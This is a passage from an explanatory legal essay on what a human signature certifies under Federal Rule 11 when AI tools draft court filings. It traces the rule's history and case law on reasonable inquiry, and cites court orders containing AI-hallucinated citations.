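# What a human signature on AI-produced work should certify

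## What is a signature for?

A signature is a name or mark that a person puts on a document to tie themselves to it. Until recently, the signer or another person working for them had usually written the words too. Lawyers, police officers, programmers and researchers now sign work that an AI system drafted, and their readers have to decide how much they can still infer from the signature. US federal courts have dealt with an older form of this problem since 1842, when a court rule first treated the signature of the lawyer bringing a case as a statement about its merits.

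A recent example is a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) that a federal court in Mississippi issued on July 20, 2025, in the name of Judge Henry T. Wingate. The order blocked parts of a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public education. Eleven of the twelve plaintiffs it named had never been plaintiffs in the case, according to Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'*. The order also quoted phrases that do not appear in the state law and relied on four people's declarations that were not in the record. Wingate (2025) later explained, in a letter to the office that runs the federal courts' administration, that a law clerk had used the generative AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had been placed on the public docket without the usual review.

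The invented phrases look like hallucination, which is plausible but false AI output, such as a nonexistent case or a made-up quotation from a real one. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Human oversight means the arrangements people use to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does.

### What a signer can assert

School officials who received the order saw a federal judge's name on it and knew they had to obey. It is less clear what else they could infer from the name. At least seven other inferences are possible, and in this case only some were true.

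| Statement | What a reader may infer | The order of July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This person, and no impostor, stands behind the document | True |
| Authorship | The signer composed the text | False: a law clerk drafted it with an AI tool |
| Reading | The signer has read the text | Unknown: Wingate's letter is silent on the point |
| Approval | The signer adopts the content and wants it to take effect | Half true: Wingate stood by the ruling and disowned the text |
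| Checking | Somebody tested the content against the law and the record | False: the draft skipped the usual review |
| Truth | The content is correct | False in many particulars |
| Willingness to answer | The signer will explain errors and bear the consequences | At first no, later yes |

Of the things a signature can imply, authorship is the one informed readers give up most easily. Law clerks draft many judicial opinions, and few lawyers would feel deceived to learn that a clerk had drafted a particular one. They would mind much more if the judge had not read it. A signer may not even know how the text was produced. In a New Jersey securities case, the judge whose name was on the opinion explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research it, without telling anyone and against the judge's own policy (Neals, 2025). The opinion reached the docket before it was reviewed. According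 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, its errors included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and motions to dismiss reported as denied when the courts had granted them.

Willingness to answer differs from the other six because it concerns the future. A person can promise to bear the consequences of a document without reading it, or read it all and still refuse to explain it. Wingate at first refused to explain his order. On August 1 he attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. By October he was telling the courts' administrators that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases cited in his orders. He had also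 added a second clerk's review and had his staff attach a printout of every cited case to the final draft. A year later, a federal appeals court threw out an injunction he had since issued in the same case and ordered the case reassigned, as Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

The general law of signatures settles only a little of this. Under a model statute from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), an electronic method can satisfy a signature requirement if it identifies a person and indicates that person's approval of the information. That covers the first and fourth rows of the table. UNCITRAL training slides add an intent to be bound by a contract, and note that a signature's functions vary between areas of law. This minimum includes neither checking nor truth, so a signature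 certifies them only if some further rule or custom adds them.

### Checked, or correct?

When an AI system drafted the work, the most important questions are whether the signer checked it and whether it is correct. People easily confuse the two. A *certification* is a statement that, under a rule, a signer makes by signing, even without having it in mind. A *certification of inquiry* is a statement that the signer checked the work with reasonable care and believes it is sound, so it can be true even if the work contains an error. A *warranty of accuracy* is a statement that the work is correct, so a single error makes it false, however careful the signer was.

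Suppose a lawyer looks up every case cited in a brief in a reputable database and reads the relevant passages, but the database has garbled one sentence. She can truthfully certify that she checked the citations, but a warranty that they are accurate would be false. Suppose a colleague files an AI draft unread and, by luck, every citation in it is right. He could have safely warranted the brief's accuracy, but he would be lying if he certified that he had checked it. Courts do not always punish people in his position. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) cites *In re Keegan Management*, a 1996 appeals decision which held that lawyers who filed a complaint without a reasonable inquiry should escape sanctions because scientific evidence unknown to them at the time turned out to justify the complaint.

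A warranty also makes the signer bear the risk of errors that careful checking would miss, whereas a certification of inquiry leaves that risk with the reader.

A warranty would be unworkable for most of what lawyers write. Risinger (1976), in *Honesty in Pleading and Its Enforcement*, pointed out that when one side alleges a fact and the other denies it, one of them must be wrong, though both may be honest. Courts exist to resolve such disputes. If every signer warranted the truth of the paper, every contested fact would leave somebody in breach. The argument is weaker for citations, because a lawyer can find out in minutes, before signing, whether a case exists. A reasonable check will catch nearly every invented case, so "I checked that this case exists" is almost as strong a guarantee as "this case exists."

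Richmond quotes a 2002 appeals decision that called a lawyer's signature on a complaint "tantamount to a warranty". The word "warranty" can mislead, because the lawyer is warranting compliance with the signature rule, and the text of that rule is about inquiry.

### From form to good ground

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure defines what a signature on a federal court filing certifies and allows sanctions (penalties or other orders against the offender) when the certification is false. It binds lawyers and parties who represent themselves, but not judges. The lawyers in the Mississippi case therefore had a written rule defining what their signatures meant, while Judge Wingate did not.

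The practice behind it began in England's Court of Chancery, which administered equity, a body of law separate from the common law. A suit there opened with a document called a bill. Court officials known as Masters examined bills for long-windedness, irrelevance and scandalous matter until Sir Thomas More, Lord Chancellor from 1529 to 1532, gave the task to counsel. Counsel signed to show that they had checked the bill's form. The signature did not certify that the suit had any basis, and apparently nobody had to show them one. Risinger describes the requirement as more a benefit than a burden to counsel, since it guaranteed that litigants consulted them before filing.

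Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the signature a second meaning. In an 1838 treatise, he wrote that it also secured counsel's guarantee that there was "good ground for the suit", judged on the instructions and the case that the client had laid before them. Counsel did not vouch for the client's facts. Risinger reads Story as saying what the signature ought to mean as much as reporting what it had meant, and finds that his sources did not support him. The Supreme Court nevertheless adopted Story's version almost word for word in Equity Rule 24 of 1842, and an English court accepted it as history in 1877.

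A 1912 revision added three statements: that the lawyer had read the pleading, that it contained no scandalous matter, and that its purpose was not delay. Neither version provided a means of enforcement. Risinger found no reported decision between 1842 and 1938 whose outcome depended on "good ground".

Many American states meanwhile required oaths, which look stricter. David Dudley Field's New York code of 1848 required one for every pleading, and most states later copied either that version or a milder one from 1849. Field hoped oaths would make pleadings more honest, but in Risinger's account they made things worse. The client could blame the lawyer's jargon for anything false, the lawyer could point to the client's oath, and neither took responsibility for the content. Prosecutions for perjury were very rare.

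### From good faith to reasonable inquiry

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in 1938, dropped the general oath. Edson Sunderland, one of the drafters, thought ordinary oaths were futile and that a certificate of counsel "seems at least worth trying". Under the original Rule 11, a lawyer's signature certified that he had read the pleading, that to the best of his knowledge, information and belief there was good ground to support it, and that it was not meant to cause delay. A court could strike a pleading "as sham and false" if the lawyer had signed it to defeat the rule's purpose, and could discipline a lawyer for a wilful violation.

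This test of subjective good faith depended on what the lawyer honestly believed. The text imposed no express duty to investigate what the client said. Courts also found very few violations. *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11*, a 1985 note in the *Indiana Law Review*, repeats Risinger's count of only 23 cases between 1938 and 1976 in which anyone tried to have a pleading struck as a sham. Even where the facts alleged proved false, courts imposed no sanction without some other sign of bad faith. One of the few successful attempts, *Freeman v. Kirby* (1961), required extreme facts. The named plaintiff knew little about the case and had never met the lawyer before the lawyer filed it.

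The Advisory Committee that drafts the rules had concluded by 1983 that Rule 11 did not deter abuse, according to its notes in the official text of the *Rules of Civil Procedure*. That year's amendment replaced "good ground" with a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry" that the paper had a sound factual basis and that its legal position rested on existing law or a good faith case for changing it. A *reasonable inquiry* is the checking a competent person would have done in the circumstances before signing. Courts judge it objectively and as of the time of signing. The amendment also removed wilfulness as a condition for discipline, extended the certification from pleadings to other papers and to people without lawyers, and made sanctions mandatory by providing that a court "shall impose" one for a violation.

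So honesty no longer protected a foolish lawyer, as it had in 1938. In *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11*, Schwarzer (1985), a federal judge, wrote that the rule left no room for a "pure heart, empty head" defense, a phrase lawyers still use. He also stressed that the key was the conduct of the lawyers and parties, not the outcome of the case. A lawyer could therefore lose badly and still have certified truthfully.

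Rule 11 issues came up more often in reported federal cases after the wording changed. The Indiana note counted fewer than 20 such cases a year from 1970 to 1978, between 30 and 40 a year from 1979 to 1982, nearly 80 in 1983, and more than 170 by the time of writing in 1985. The numbers were already rising before the amendment, so it cannot explain all of the growth, but mandatory sanctions, with the prospect of recovering legal fees from the other side, are a likely reason for much of it.

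In 1993 the committee eased the rule on sanctions but widened the lawyer's duty. It changed "shall" to "may", so judges now decide whether to impose sanctions, and an opponent seeking them must first allow 21 days for the paper to be withdrawn or corrected. The committee also extended the certification beyond the signature, so a lawyer now makes it by "signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating" a paper. In the committee's example, a lawyer who insists on a claim at a pretrial conference presents it again, and the court measures her duty as of that moment. By the same logic, a lawyer who learns after filing that a cited case does not exist, but keeps arguing from the brief, certifies it a second time, which is worse because she now knows the citation is false.

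The amendment also changed who certifies. Under the 1983 text, a client who had a lawyer but signed a paper anyway also made the certification, and in *Business Guides* (1991) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the objective standard applied to such clients. Two years later, the amendment limited the certification to lawyers and unrepresented parties. A 2007 revision changed only the style.

### What Rule 11 certifies now

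Rule 11(a) requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in his or her own name, with an address, e-mail address and telephone number. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. No oath is necessary unless another rule or a statute requires one. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

Rule 11(b) lists four things that a person certifies by presenting a paper. In plain words:

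1. I am not filing this for an improper purpose, such as harassing someone, causing needless delay or running up costs.
2. The legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
3. The factual claims have evidence behind them. Where I have specifically marked a claim as needing more investigation, it will likely have evidence once I have had a fair chance to look.
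4. Where I deny the other side's facts, the evidence warrants the denial. Where I have marked a denial as such, it reasonably rests on my belief or on a lack of information.

The signer does not guarantee any of the four, but certifies that she believes them, as far as she knows, after making "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The requirement to report one's belief honestly goes back, in substance, to 1938. The inquiry requirement dates from 1983 and is more demanding, because a sincere belief does not count unless the signer has checked it. According to the committee's notes on the third item in the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the signer certifies that there is evidentiary support for an allegation, not that the party will prevail on it.

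A signer under Rule 11 therefore certifies that they have made an inquiry. The rule covers four of the seven statements in the table: identity through the signature and contact details, approval through presenting the paper, checking through the qualifier, and answerability through the threat of sanctions. It does not cover truth or authorship. The signer certifies the same four things whether a partner, a junior associate or an AI system wrote the draft.

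Rule-makers, not the nature of signatures, determine what a signature certifies, and they have changed it several times, once relying on Story's inaccurate history. The clearest example is the signer's certification of having read the paper. The 1912 rule required it, and the 1938 and 1983 versions kept it. The 1993 committee removed it as unnecessary because the other duties "obviously require" that somebody read a paper before filing it. That was a fair assumption when a person had to write every brief, because at least the author had seen the words. Now an AI draft can reach a court without anyone having read it, and the committee is free to restore the certification.

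## How much checking is a reasonable inquiry?

Rule 11 doesn't specify how many hours a lawyer must spend checking or what steps she must take. To apply the objective test, a judge considers what the lawyer knew when she signed, along with what a competent lawyer would have found out by then with the time and sources available. The judge then asks whether someone who knew all that could reasonably have believed that the paper had support in fact and law.

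A lawyer who skips a reasonable inquiry is liable even if he believes in good faith that the claim is sound. Barkett (1996) held this in *Worldwide Primates, Inc. v. McGreal*, upholding a $25,000 sanction against Paul Bass, a Florida lawyer who had sued the animal rights activist Shirley McGreal on behalf of a wildlife dealer. McGreal had written two letters criticizing the dealer to one of its customers, and had enclosed government documents that supported what she wrote. Bass read the letters but never asked to see the enclosures. The claim also required proof that the letters had caused the dealer a loss. Bass took the word of the dealer's president, whom he had known for about 15 years, and asked for no figures. He also did not call the customer, whose president had already told the dealer that the letters would make no difference.

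According to Richmond, courts apply the objective test when the other side asks for sanctions, but the regional federal appeals courts (circuits) disagree about which test applies when a judge raises the matter unprompted. The First and Fifth Circuits still apply the objective test. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith, because the lawyer does not get 21 days to withdraw the paper, as they would if an opponent had filed a motion. An honest lawyer who did no research may therefore avoid sanctions there if only the judge objects.

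The judge must also ignore how the case turned out. Lawyers often file before they can see the other side's documents, and a claim that looked strong may prove weak once they do. In *Corley v. Rosewood Care Center* (2004), which Richmond quotes, the Seventh Circuit held that sanctions are not justified merely because a claim turned out to be groundless. But the judge still considers what the lawyer should have known at the time as well as what she actually knew, because otherwise she could defend herself by pleading ignorance.

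### What makes an inquiry longer or shorter

The Advisory Committee's note on the 1983 amendment gave courts four things to consider: how much time the signer had, whether he had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper took a plausible view of the law, and whether he depended on another lawyer, such as the one who referred the case. Appeals courts soon added to the list. In *Brown v. Federation of State Medical Boards* (1987), the Seventh Circuit included the complexity of the facts and whether discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, would have helped develop them. The Fifth Circuit used a similar list in *Thomas v. Capital Security Services* (1988) and asked whether an investigation before filing was feasible.

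A signer gets the benefit of a factor only if it really stood in the way of checking. Bass did not argue that he was short of time, that his client was the only possible source, or that he had depended on another lawyer, so Barkett saw no reason why he should have taken the client's word. (Reliance on another lawyer can reduce what a signer must do, but only within limits, because the duty is non-delegable: it stays with the signer even when others do the work.)

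Access to the facts can matter as much as time. *Sanctions Under Rule 11* (Solovy, Hirsch and Simpson, 2010), a practice guide, separates evidence in the client's hands, all of which the lawyer must review, from evidence that only the opponent controls. Claims about what a company's managers secretly knew are difficult because most of the proof is in the company's files. By 1991, complaints had led the Advisory Committee to concede that the rule sometimes caused problems for parties who needed discovery to find out whether their beliefs had support. The Committee's answer, added to the rule in 1993, lets a signer who cannot check a factual claim mark it as needing more investigation and still sign truthfully.

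Courts also apply the test claim by claim, so adequate work on one claim does not excuse neglect of another. In *View Engineering v. Robotic Vision*, a patent dispute whose appeal opinion is on Justia, Robotic's lawyers filed counterclaims on eight patents. The trial judge found that they had failed to inquire reasonably into the facts on six, and awarded the other side the same proportion of its legal fees, 75 percent.

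### Checking the law

Inquiry into law is easier than inquiry into fact in that the lawyer can do it alone. Anyone with a library or a database can look up statutes and decisions, so a lawyer can hardly blame the client or the opponent for withholding them. She can still offer lack of time or the complexity of the question as an excuse.

It is harder in another respect, because research may not produce a definite answer. Rule 11 permits arguments for changing the law, and a lawyer who makes one is asking for something that existing decisions do not provide. Quackenbos (1990), in *Rule 11 and Papers Not Warranted by Law*, observed that no bright line separates a weak legal position from a sanctionable one.

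Courts disagreed about how much of a lawyer's research had to appear in what she filed. *Golden Eagle v. Burroughs* raised the questions of whether she must cite decisions that go against her, whether she must say when she is asking for a change in the law, and whether she must make a reasonable argument herself or it is enough that somebody could have made one. Schwarzer, the judge who had ruled out the "pure heart, empty head" defense, sanctioned lawyers who had left out a contrary decision and had not said that they were arguing for an extension of the law. He thought the existence of a reasonable argument for their position was no excuse, since they had not made it when they filed.

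The Ninth Circuit reversed Schwarzer in 1986 on all three points. The Seventh Circuit sided with him and condemned the "ostrich-like tactic" of pretending that an adverse decision did not exist. The Second Circuit had at first asked whether a reasonable argument "can be" advanced, and later whether one "has been". Quackenbos preferred the Ninth Circuit's approach and would have allowed sanctions only if the position had no legal basis and the lawyer had failed to research it.

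The Ninth Circuit's reasoning probably should not protect a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case, even for a correct proposition. Although that reasoning requires only a reasonable argument somewhere in the law books, inventing a case is a different fault from leaving one out. The lawyers in *Golden Eagle* argued badly from real law, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case makes a false statement about what the law contains, which a single search would have exposed.

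### Nine wrong accusations out of ten

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) gives an unusually exact account of how much work a skipped inquiry would have taken. Business Guides published directories for 18 areas of retail trade. To catch copiers, it planted small falsehoods, which it called seeds: transposed digits in a zip code, a misspelled name, or a whole listing for a business that did not exist. The company treated a seed in a rival's directory as evidence of copying.

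In October 1986 Business Guides sued Chromatic, a one-man company run from a garage in California, and applied for a temporary restraining order. Business Guides' president and a lawyer from the firm Finley, Kumble signed the application. Sworn statements, filed under seal, alleged that ten seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory. They identified the listings but not what was false in each.

Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk telephoned the law firm to ask. This was apparently the first time the firm had put the question to its client. Business Guides' director of research, Michael Lambe, looked into it for a few minutes, and the firm withdrew three of the ten accusations. That made the judge suspicious, so the clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses in the listings and found that nine of the ten listings contained no false information. Unaware of this, the firm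 drew up a new sworn statement for Lambe about the remaining seven accusations. On the morning of the hearing, he crossed out one more and signed. Five of the six accusations he left in were wrong.

At two sanctions hearings, the company and its lawyers called the errors a coincidence. At a third, they explained how the errors had arisen. The company usually planted its seeds before publication and kept a list. This time an employee had compiled the list afterwards, by comparing the printed directory with the questionnaires that businesses had filled in and counting every difference as a seed. She assumed that the questionnaires were right, but some contained mistakes that proofreaders had corrected before printing. Chromatic's listings matched Business Guides' listings in those cases because both directories were accurate. The tenth seed was a fictional company, but Chromatic said that Business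 Guides had planted it in Chromatic's directory by mailing in a questionnaire. Business Guides did not deny this.

The trial court excused the law firm for the first application, because the matter had seemed urgent and an experienced corporate client had supplied the facts. It did not excuse the client, which could have checked them. After a few minutes' work showed that three accusations were unfounded, the firm no longer had an excuse, and the court found that both firm and client had violated the rule by failing to check the rest. It dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66, the amount of Chromatic's legal expenses and costs. The firm had dissolved by then, and bankruptcy law paused the proceedings against it.

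Business Guides argued that a client with a lawyer should be liable only for bad faith, and lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. But the majority accepted that, under the objective standard, what is reasonable for a client may differ from what is reasonable for a lawyer. A client can often investigate the facts better than a lawyer can, but may be less able to investigate the law. Represented clients no longer make the certification, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who does, so a reasonable inquiry depends on what that signer was in a position to find out.

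### What a check costs, and what it saves

The trial judge wrote that Business Guides could have avoided the affair if it "simply had spent an hour, like the court's law clerk did". Judges in negligence cases sometimes make a similar comparison explicitly, treating a precaution as worth taking if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

Suppose the hour of telephone calls would have cost $200. Weighed against Chromatic's $13,865.66 alone, the calls were worth making if there was more than about a 1.4 percent chance that they would reveal a fatal error. The real threshold was lower, because this sum leaves out the court's time and the risk that a judge would restrain a small business on false evidence. After three of the ten accusations had failed, the chance that others were wrong was far above this threshold. This explains why the firm's trust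 in its client was arguably reasonable on October 31, when it filed the suit, and clearly unreasonable a week later.

The Seventh Circuit has come close to adopting this reading. In *Szabo Food Service v. Canteen* (1987), it wrote that the amount of research required depends on the time available and the probability that more research would turn up something important, and that Rule 11 does not require steps that are not cost-justified. Other courts usually list the committee's factors and announce a result without saying how much weight each factor gets.

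A cost-benefit calculation would sometimes give a different answer from the committee's, because the committee's list leaves out how much harm an error would do. The list does include time pressure, which reduces what a signer must do. Yet mistakes are often most dangerous in urgent applications, since a judge may have to act before hearing the other side. Finley, Kumble benefited from this allowance for time pressure. It signed an application for an emergency order without knowing what was supposed to be false in any of the ten listings, and it could have found out that three were bad by asking its client one question. On a cost-benefit view, the firm should have been at fault from the start.

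Courts are reluctant to excuse a signer who checked nothing, even if the calculation would excuse her because the source was very reliable and the stakes were small. Barkett repeated the Eleventh Circuit's view that the rule requires "some prefiling inquiry", and did not accept even a long friendship with the client as a substitute. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding how much a signer must check than whether she must check at all.

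### The signer who guessed right

Business Guides did not check and was wrong. Courts have found it harder to deal with lawyers who did not check and were right.

In *Moore v. Keegan Management Co* (Williams 1994), a federal trial judge in California fined two lawyers and their two firms $25,000 each over a securities suit. Keegan ran weight-loss centers and had sold shares to the public in December 1989. In the spring of 1990, newspapers and congressional hearings discussed claims that weight-loss programs like Keegan's caused gallbladder disease, and the share price collapsed. The lawyers sued in early 1991, alleging that Keegan had known of the danger before the sale or had recklessly ignored it.

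Williams reviewed everything the lawyers had when they filed and concluded that they had guessed. They had press reports and congressional testimony, all from after the sale, and an interview with one former customer, who fell ill three months after the sale. Other lawyers, who were suing over gallbladder injuries, had assured them that there was evidence from before the sale, but the filing lawyers had been unable to verify this. Two of the newspaper articles mentioned a medical study from August 1989 that linked rapid weight loss to gallstones, but Williams saw no sign that the lawyers had read it.

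The lawyers later produced the study, along with an expert who said that the link was well established before the sale. Williams accepted that this evidence would have justified the suit if they had had it when they filed. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Keegan Management Co., Securities Litigation*, Poole (1996) reversed the sanctions on that point. Williams had asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have believed the complaint given what these lawyers knew, but Poole held that he should have considered what a reasonable lawyer would have known. Such a lawyer would have found the study, so the complaint was well founded even though the people who signed it did not know why. In the Ninth Circuit, then, a complaint is frivolous only if it is baseless and the lawyer also failed to inquire. The Ninth Circuit (2010) was still applying this two-part test.

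Poole's test does not simply reward lawyers for how a case turns out. The clients in *Keegan* lost, but a study that anyone could have read before the suit began saved their lawyers. On Poole's wording, evidence that did not exist until afterwards should not help.

One of the three judges, Diarmuid O'Scannlain, dissented on this issue. He accused the majority of letting lawyers file on a hunch, and quoted the Third Circuit's view that "a shot in the dark is a sanctionable event" even when it hits. By Poole's count, the First, Second and Eleventh Circuits agreed with the Ninth at the time, while the Third and Seventh disagreed.

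| | The paper had a sound basis | The paper was baseless |
|---|---|---|
| The signer inquired reasonably | No sanction | No sanction |
| The signer did not | No sanction in the First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits; sanctions possible in the Third and Seventh | Sanctions possible everywhere |

O'Scannlain had the better argument on the wording of the rule. The signer certifies a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry", so a lawyer who made no inquiry has certified something false, even if she later finds a supporting study.

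Poole's strongest reasons are about enforcement. He thought that punishing lawyers for complaints with merit would do little to deter complaints without it, and would encourage "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the lawyers' conduct. The concern about side disputes is serious, because to find out how a lawyer prepared a sound complaint, a judge has to hold a hearing about something that did the other side little harm. The argument about deterrence is less convincing, because a lawyer deciding whether to check does not yet know whether her guess is right. If lucky guesses go unpunished, she has less reason to find out. Willging (1988), in *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process*, drew on interviews with 36 judges and 60 lawyers and concluded that the 1983 rule had begun to deter frivolous filings mainly by making lawyers more aware of their duty to investigate first. A court that overlooks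 a missing investigation weakens that effect, although the interviews took place before *Keegan* and cannot show how much.

So the duty concerns the process, but in some circuits whether a breach has any consequences depends on the quality of the product. In ordinary litigation, judging the process and judging the product rarely give different results, because hardly anyone asks how a lawyer prepared a paper until somebody finds a mistake in it. The results differ much more when the drafts are usually right. If an AI system gets 99 filings in 100 right and a lawyer signs all 100 unread, a court that looks at the process could find 100 violations, while a court that looks only for baseless papers will find one.

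### Learning that the paper is wrong

Signers also find errors after filing. Under the 1983 text, the Fifth Circuit held in *Thomas* that Rule 11 gave lawyers no continuing duty to re-examine their papers, and compared a court's review to a snapshot taken at the moment of signing. Solovy and colleagues recount that the Advisory Committee acknowledged in 1991 that the rule gave lawyers little incentive, and "perhaps a disincentive", to abandon a position that had lost its support. In *Business Guides*, for example, the judge began his own investigation because the company had withdrawn three accusations.

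The 1993 amendments dealt with part of this problem by giving lawyers 21 days to withdraw a paper and by treating "later advocating" it as a renewed certification. Richmond explains that courts judge each presentation by what the lawyer knew or should have known at the time, so the renewed certification is compatible with the bar on hindsight. If a lawyer signs a paper in January after careful checking, a fact that emerges in June cannot make that signature a violation, but it counts against the lawyer who argues from the same paper in July.

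The change also closed a gap that had helped Business Guides. The trial court had found that the company's "coincidence" defense was a further violation, but the Ninth Circuit set that finding aside because the company had made it orally.

A signer who finds one error may also have a duty to look for others. When Lambe and the law firm prepared his second statement, they knew that three of the ten accusations were false, and all ten came from the same list. They needed to find out what was wrong with the list before signing anything else that depended on it, rather than just delete the three accusations they knew were false.

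Rule 11 does not require the signer to announce the error, however. According to the committee's 1993 note, a party whose allegation turns out to lack evidence must stop advocating it but need not formally amend the pleading. Lawyers' professional rules go further. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that she has made to a court. A lawyer who discovers an invented case in a brief she has filed could comply with Rule 11 by never relying on the case again, but Rule 3.3 would require her to tell the judge, at least if the case mattered to her argument.

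## When may a signer rely on a junior, a colleague or an AI system?

Senior lawyers rarely do all the work behind the papers they sign. A junior lawyer may find the cases, an investigator may interview the witnesses, and a lawyer at another firm may supply the first draft. The authorities on Rule 11 seem to disagree about how far the signer may rely on their work without checking it.

On the strict view, which the U.S. Supreme Court took in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to decide that a court paper is sound. Ray LeFlore had signed court papers for his law firm, and the trial judge fined the firm. The Supreme Court reversed because the rule then allowed a penalty only against the "person who signed", which meant the individual lawyer even when he signed expressly on the firm's behalf. As Richmond quotes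 the opinion, the signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

The Advisory Committee's 1983 note is more lenient, because it lets reliance on another lawyer count in the signer's favor. But if every signer must apply her own judgment, it is hard to see how relying on someone else's could help her.

The two views are compatible if the signer delegates the work but not the decision. Suppose a junior finds twelve cases and writes a memo with the key passages attached. A partner who reads the passages and agrees that they support the argument has delegated only the search. If she reads only the memo's conclusion and signs, she has delegated the decision too, which *Pavelic* does not allow. Even the careful partner still depends on the junior to find any cases that go the other way, since the attached passages don't show whether he missed one.

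In 1993 the rule-makers reversed *Pavelic* on who pays, adopting the position Justice Thurgood Marshall had taken in his lone dissent. Courts must now hold a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee, except in exceptional circumstances. The committee reasoned that an opponent's motion comes with 21 days' warning, which gives the firm its own chance to withdraw the paper. The signer keeps the personal duty and is liable alongside the firm. A court may also penalize any lawyer who is "responsible for the violation", which can include a junior who drafted the paper but never signed it.

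### One complaint, three filings

The Third Circuit's *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc.* (1994) shows how far a signer may rely on another lawyer's work. On November 4, 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insiders at U.S. Healthcare had sold shares shortly before the price fell 17 percent. James Malone, a securities lawyer, read the article that morning and collected other press coverage, five years of the company's financial figures and the insiders' trading reports. He then telephoned a shareholder, Robert Greenfield, and by the end of the day had filed a complaint in Greenfield's name alleging that the company had misled investors. The next day he filed the same text for another shareholder, Allen Strunk, whose New York lawyer had asked him to take the case.

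Arnold Levin had known Malone's firm for years and respected it. He read the article and Malone's complaint, and passed the complaint to Harris Sklar, who had a client with shares in the company. On November 6 Levin and Sklar filed it for Scott and Patricia Garr, changing only the plaintiffs' names and the number of shares.

| Plaintiff | Signer | What the signer had examined | Trial judge's view of the inquiry |
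|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | Malone | The article, other press coverage, financial data, trading reports | Adequate on the company's conduct, inadequate on whether Greenfield could represent other shareholders |
| Strunk | Malone | The same | No violation |
| The Garrs | Levin and Sklar | The article and Malone's complaint | Inadequate |

So identical allegations were properly certified in Strunk's case but not in the Garrs'. Malone's own violation concerned his client Greenfield, a retired corporate lawyer, who first read the complaint four days after Malone filed it and told him to withdraw it. Greenfield knew of no basis for the suit, and his son did substantial business with U.S. Healthcare. The judge ordered Malone to pay $24,697.50, and Levin and Sklar to pay $1,428 each.

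Levin and Sklar appealed and lost. The Third Circuit accepted that a signer may sometimes rely on another person's inquiry, as when a lawyer relies on witnesses to an accident. But Levin and Sklar had relied on Malone for the entire case, and no deadline had forced them to. They could have asked him for his materials, driven to his office in the suburbs or found the same public documents themselves. Their complaint accused the company of filing false reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but neither lawyer claimed to have read the reports. Nothing in the newspaper article suggested that the reports were false.

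The court faulted Levin and Sklar for failing to look at what Malone had gathered, but did not require them to repeat his research. It also considered the objection that a second review would have been pointless because the first was adequate, and answered that another lawyer might read the same materials and reach the opposite conclusion. This is a good reason for a second review by someone who may judge the materials differently, but a weaker one when the reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes, as may happen when an AI system checks its own draft.

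Judge Jane Roth dissented. She thought the two lawyers' conduct "fell far short of the ideal", but like Poole in *Keegan*, she would not have sanctioned lawyers whose complaint had merit. She argued that most complaints filed without checking turn out to lack merit, so courts could still punish nearly all the lawyers who file them, and a lawyer would have little reason to take the risk. She also feared that the majority's rule would reward opponents for looking for violations. U.S. Healthcare had sent somebody to wait in the clerk's office for copycat complaints, and it filed a sanctions motion of more than 100 pages on the day the Garrs sued.

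Roth was right about that incentive. Her argument about deterrence works for a lawyer who guesses wildly, but Levin copied a specialist whose work was usually good, so he ran little risk of being caught with a baseless paper. (The merit of these complaints is itself an assumption. The trial judge seems to have thought them valid on their face, but the suits ended before anyone tested the facts.)

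Courts have been more willing to allow reliance when the signer could not easily check the source. In *Business Guides*, the trial judge at first excused the law firm for trusting an experienced corporate client about facts in the client's own files. In *Garr*, the judge would not say that Malone had inquired too little into Strunk, a client who came to him through another lawyer.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a court considered how far a lawyer's duty of inquiry extends to an expert witness's work. The Minnesota attorney general's office had filed a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, that included citations invented by an AI tool. The judge believed that the office had not known about the fake citations, according to the opinion as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). But she suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now require lawyers to ask their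 witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify the results.

Another legal blog, ndtexblog, objected that a witness who signs under penalty of perjury already has enough reason to be truthful, and that lawyers should be able to rely on that unless something looks badly wrong. The objection is sound for things only the witness knows, but less convincing for citations, which anyone can look up. Perjury also requires the witness to know that the statement is false, so the threat of prosecution does little to stop him from passing on an error he has not noticed.

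### An oath on a son-in-law's word

Dora Surowitz, a Polish immigrant with little education and limited English, owned shares in Hilton Hotels. When the company sent her a notice about buying back stock, she showed it to her son-in-law, Irving Brilliant, who suspected fraud. Quimbee's case summary, *Surowitz v. Hilton Hotels Corp*, describes him as a professional investment adviser with a law degree from Harvard and a master's in economics from Columbia. He and a lawyer he knew prepared a 60-page complaint against Hilton's officers and directors, which had to be in her name because she was the shareholder.

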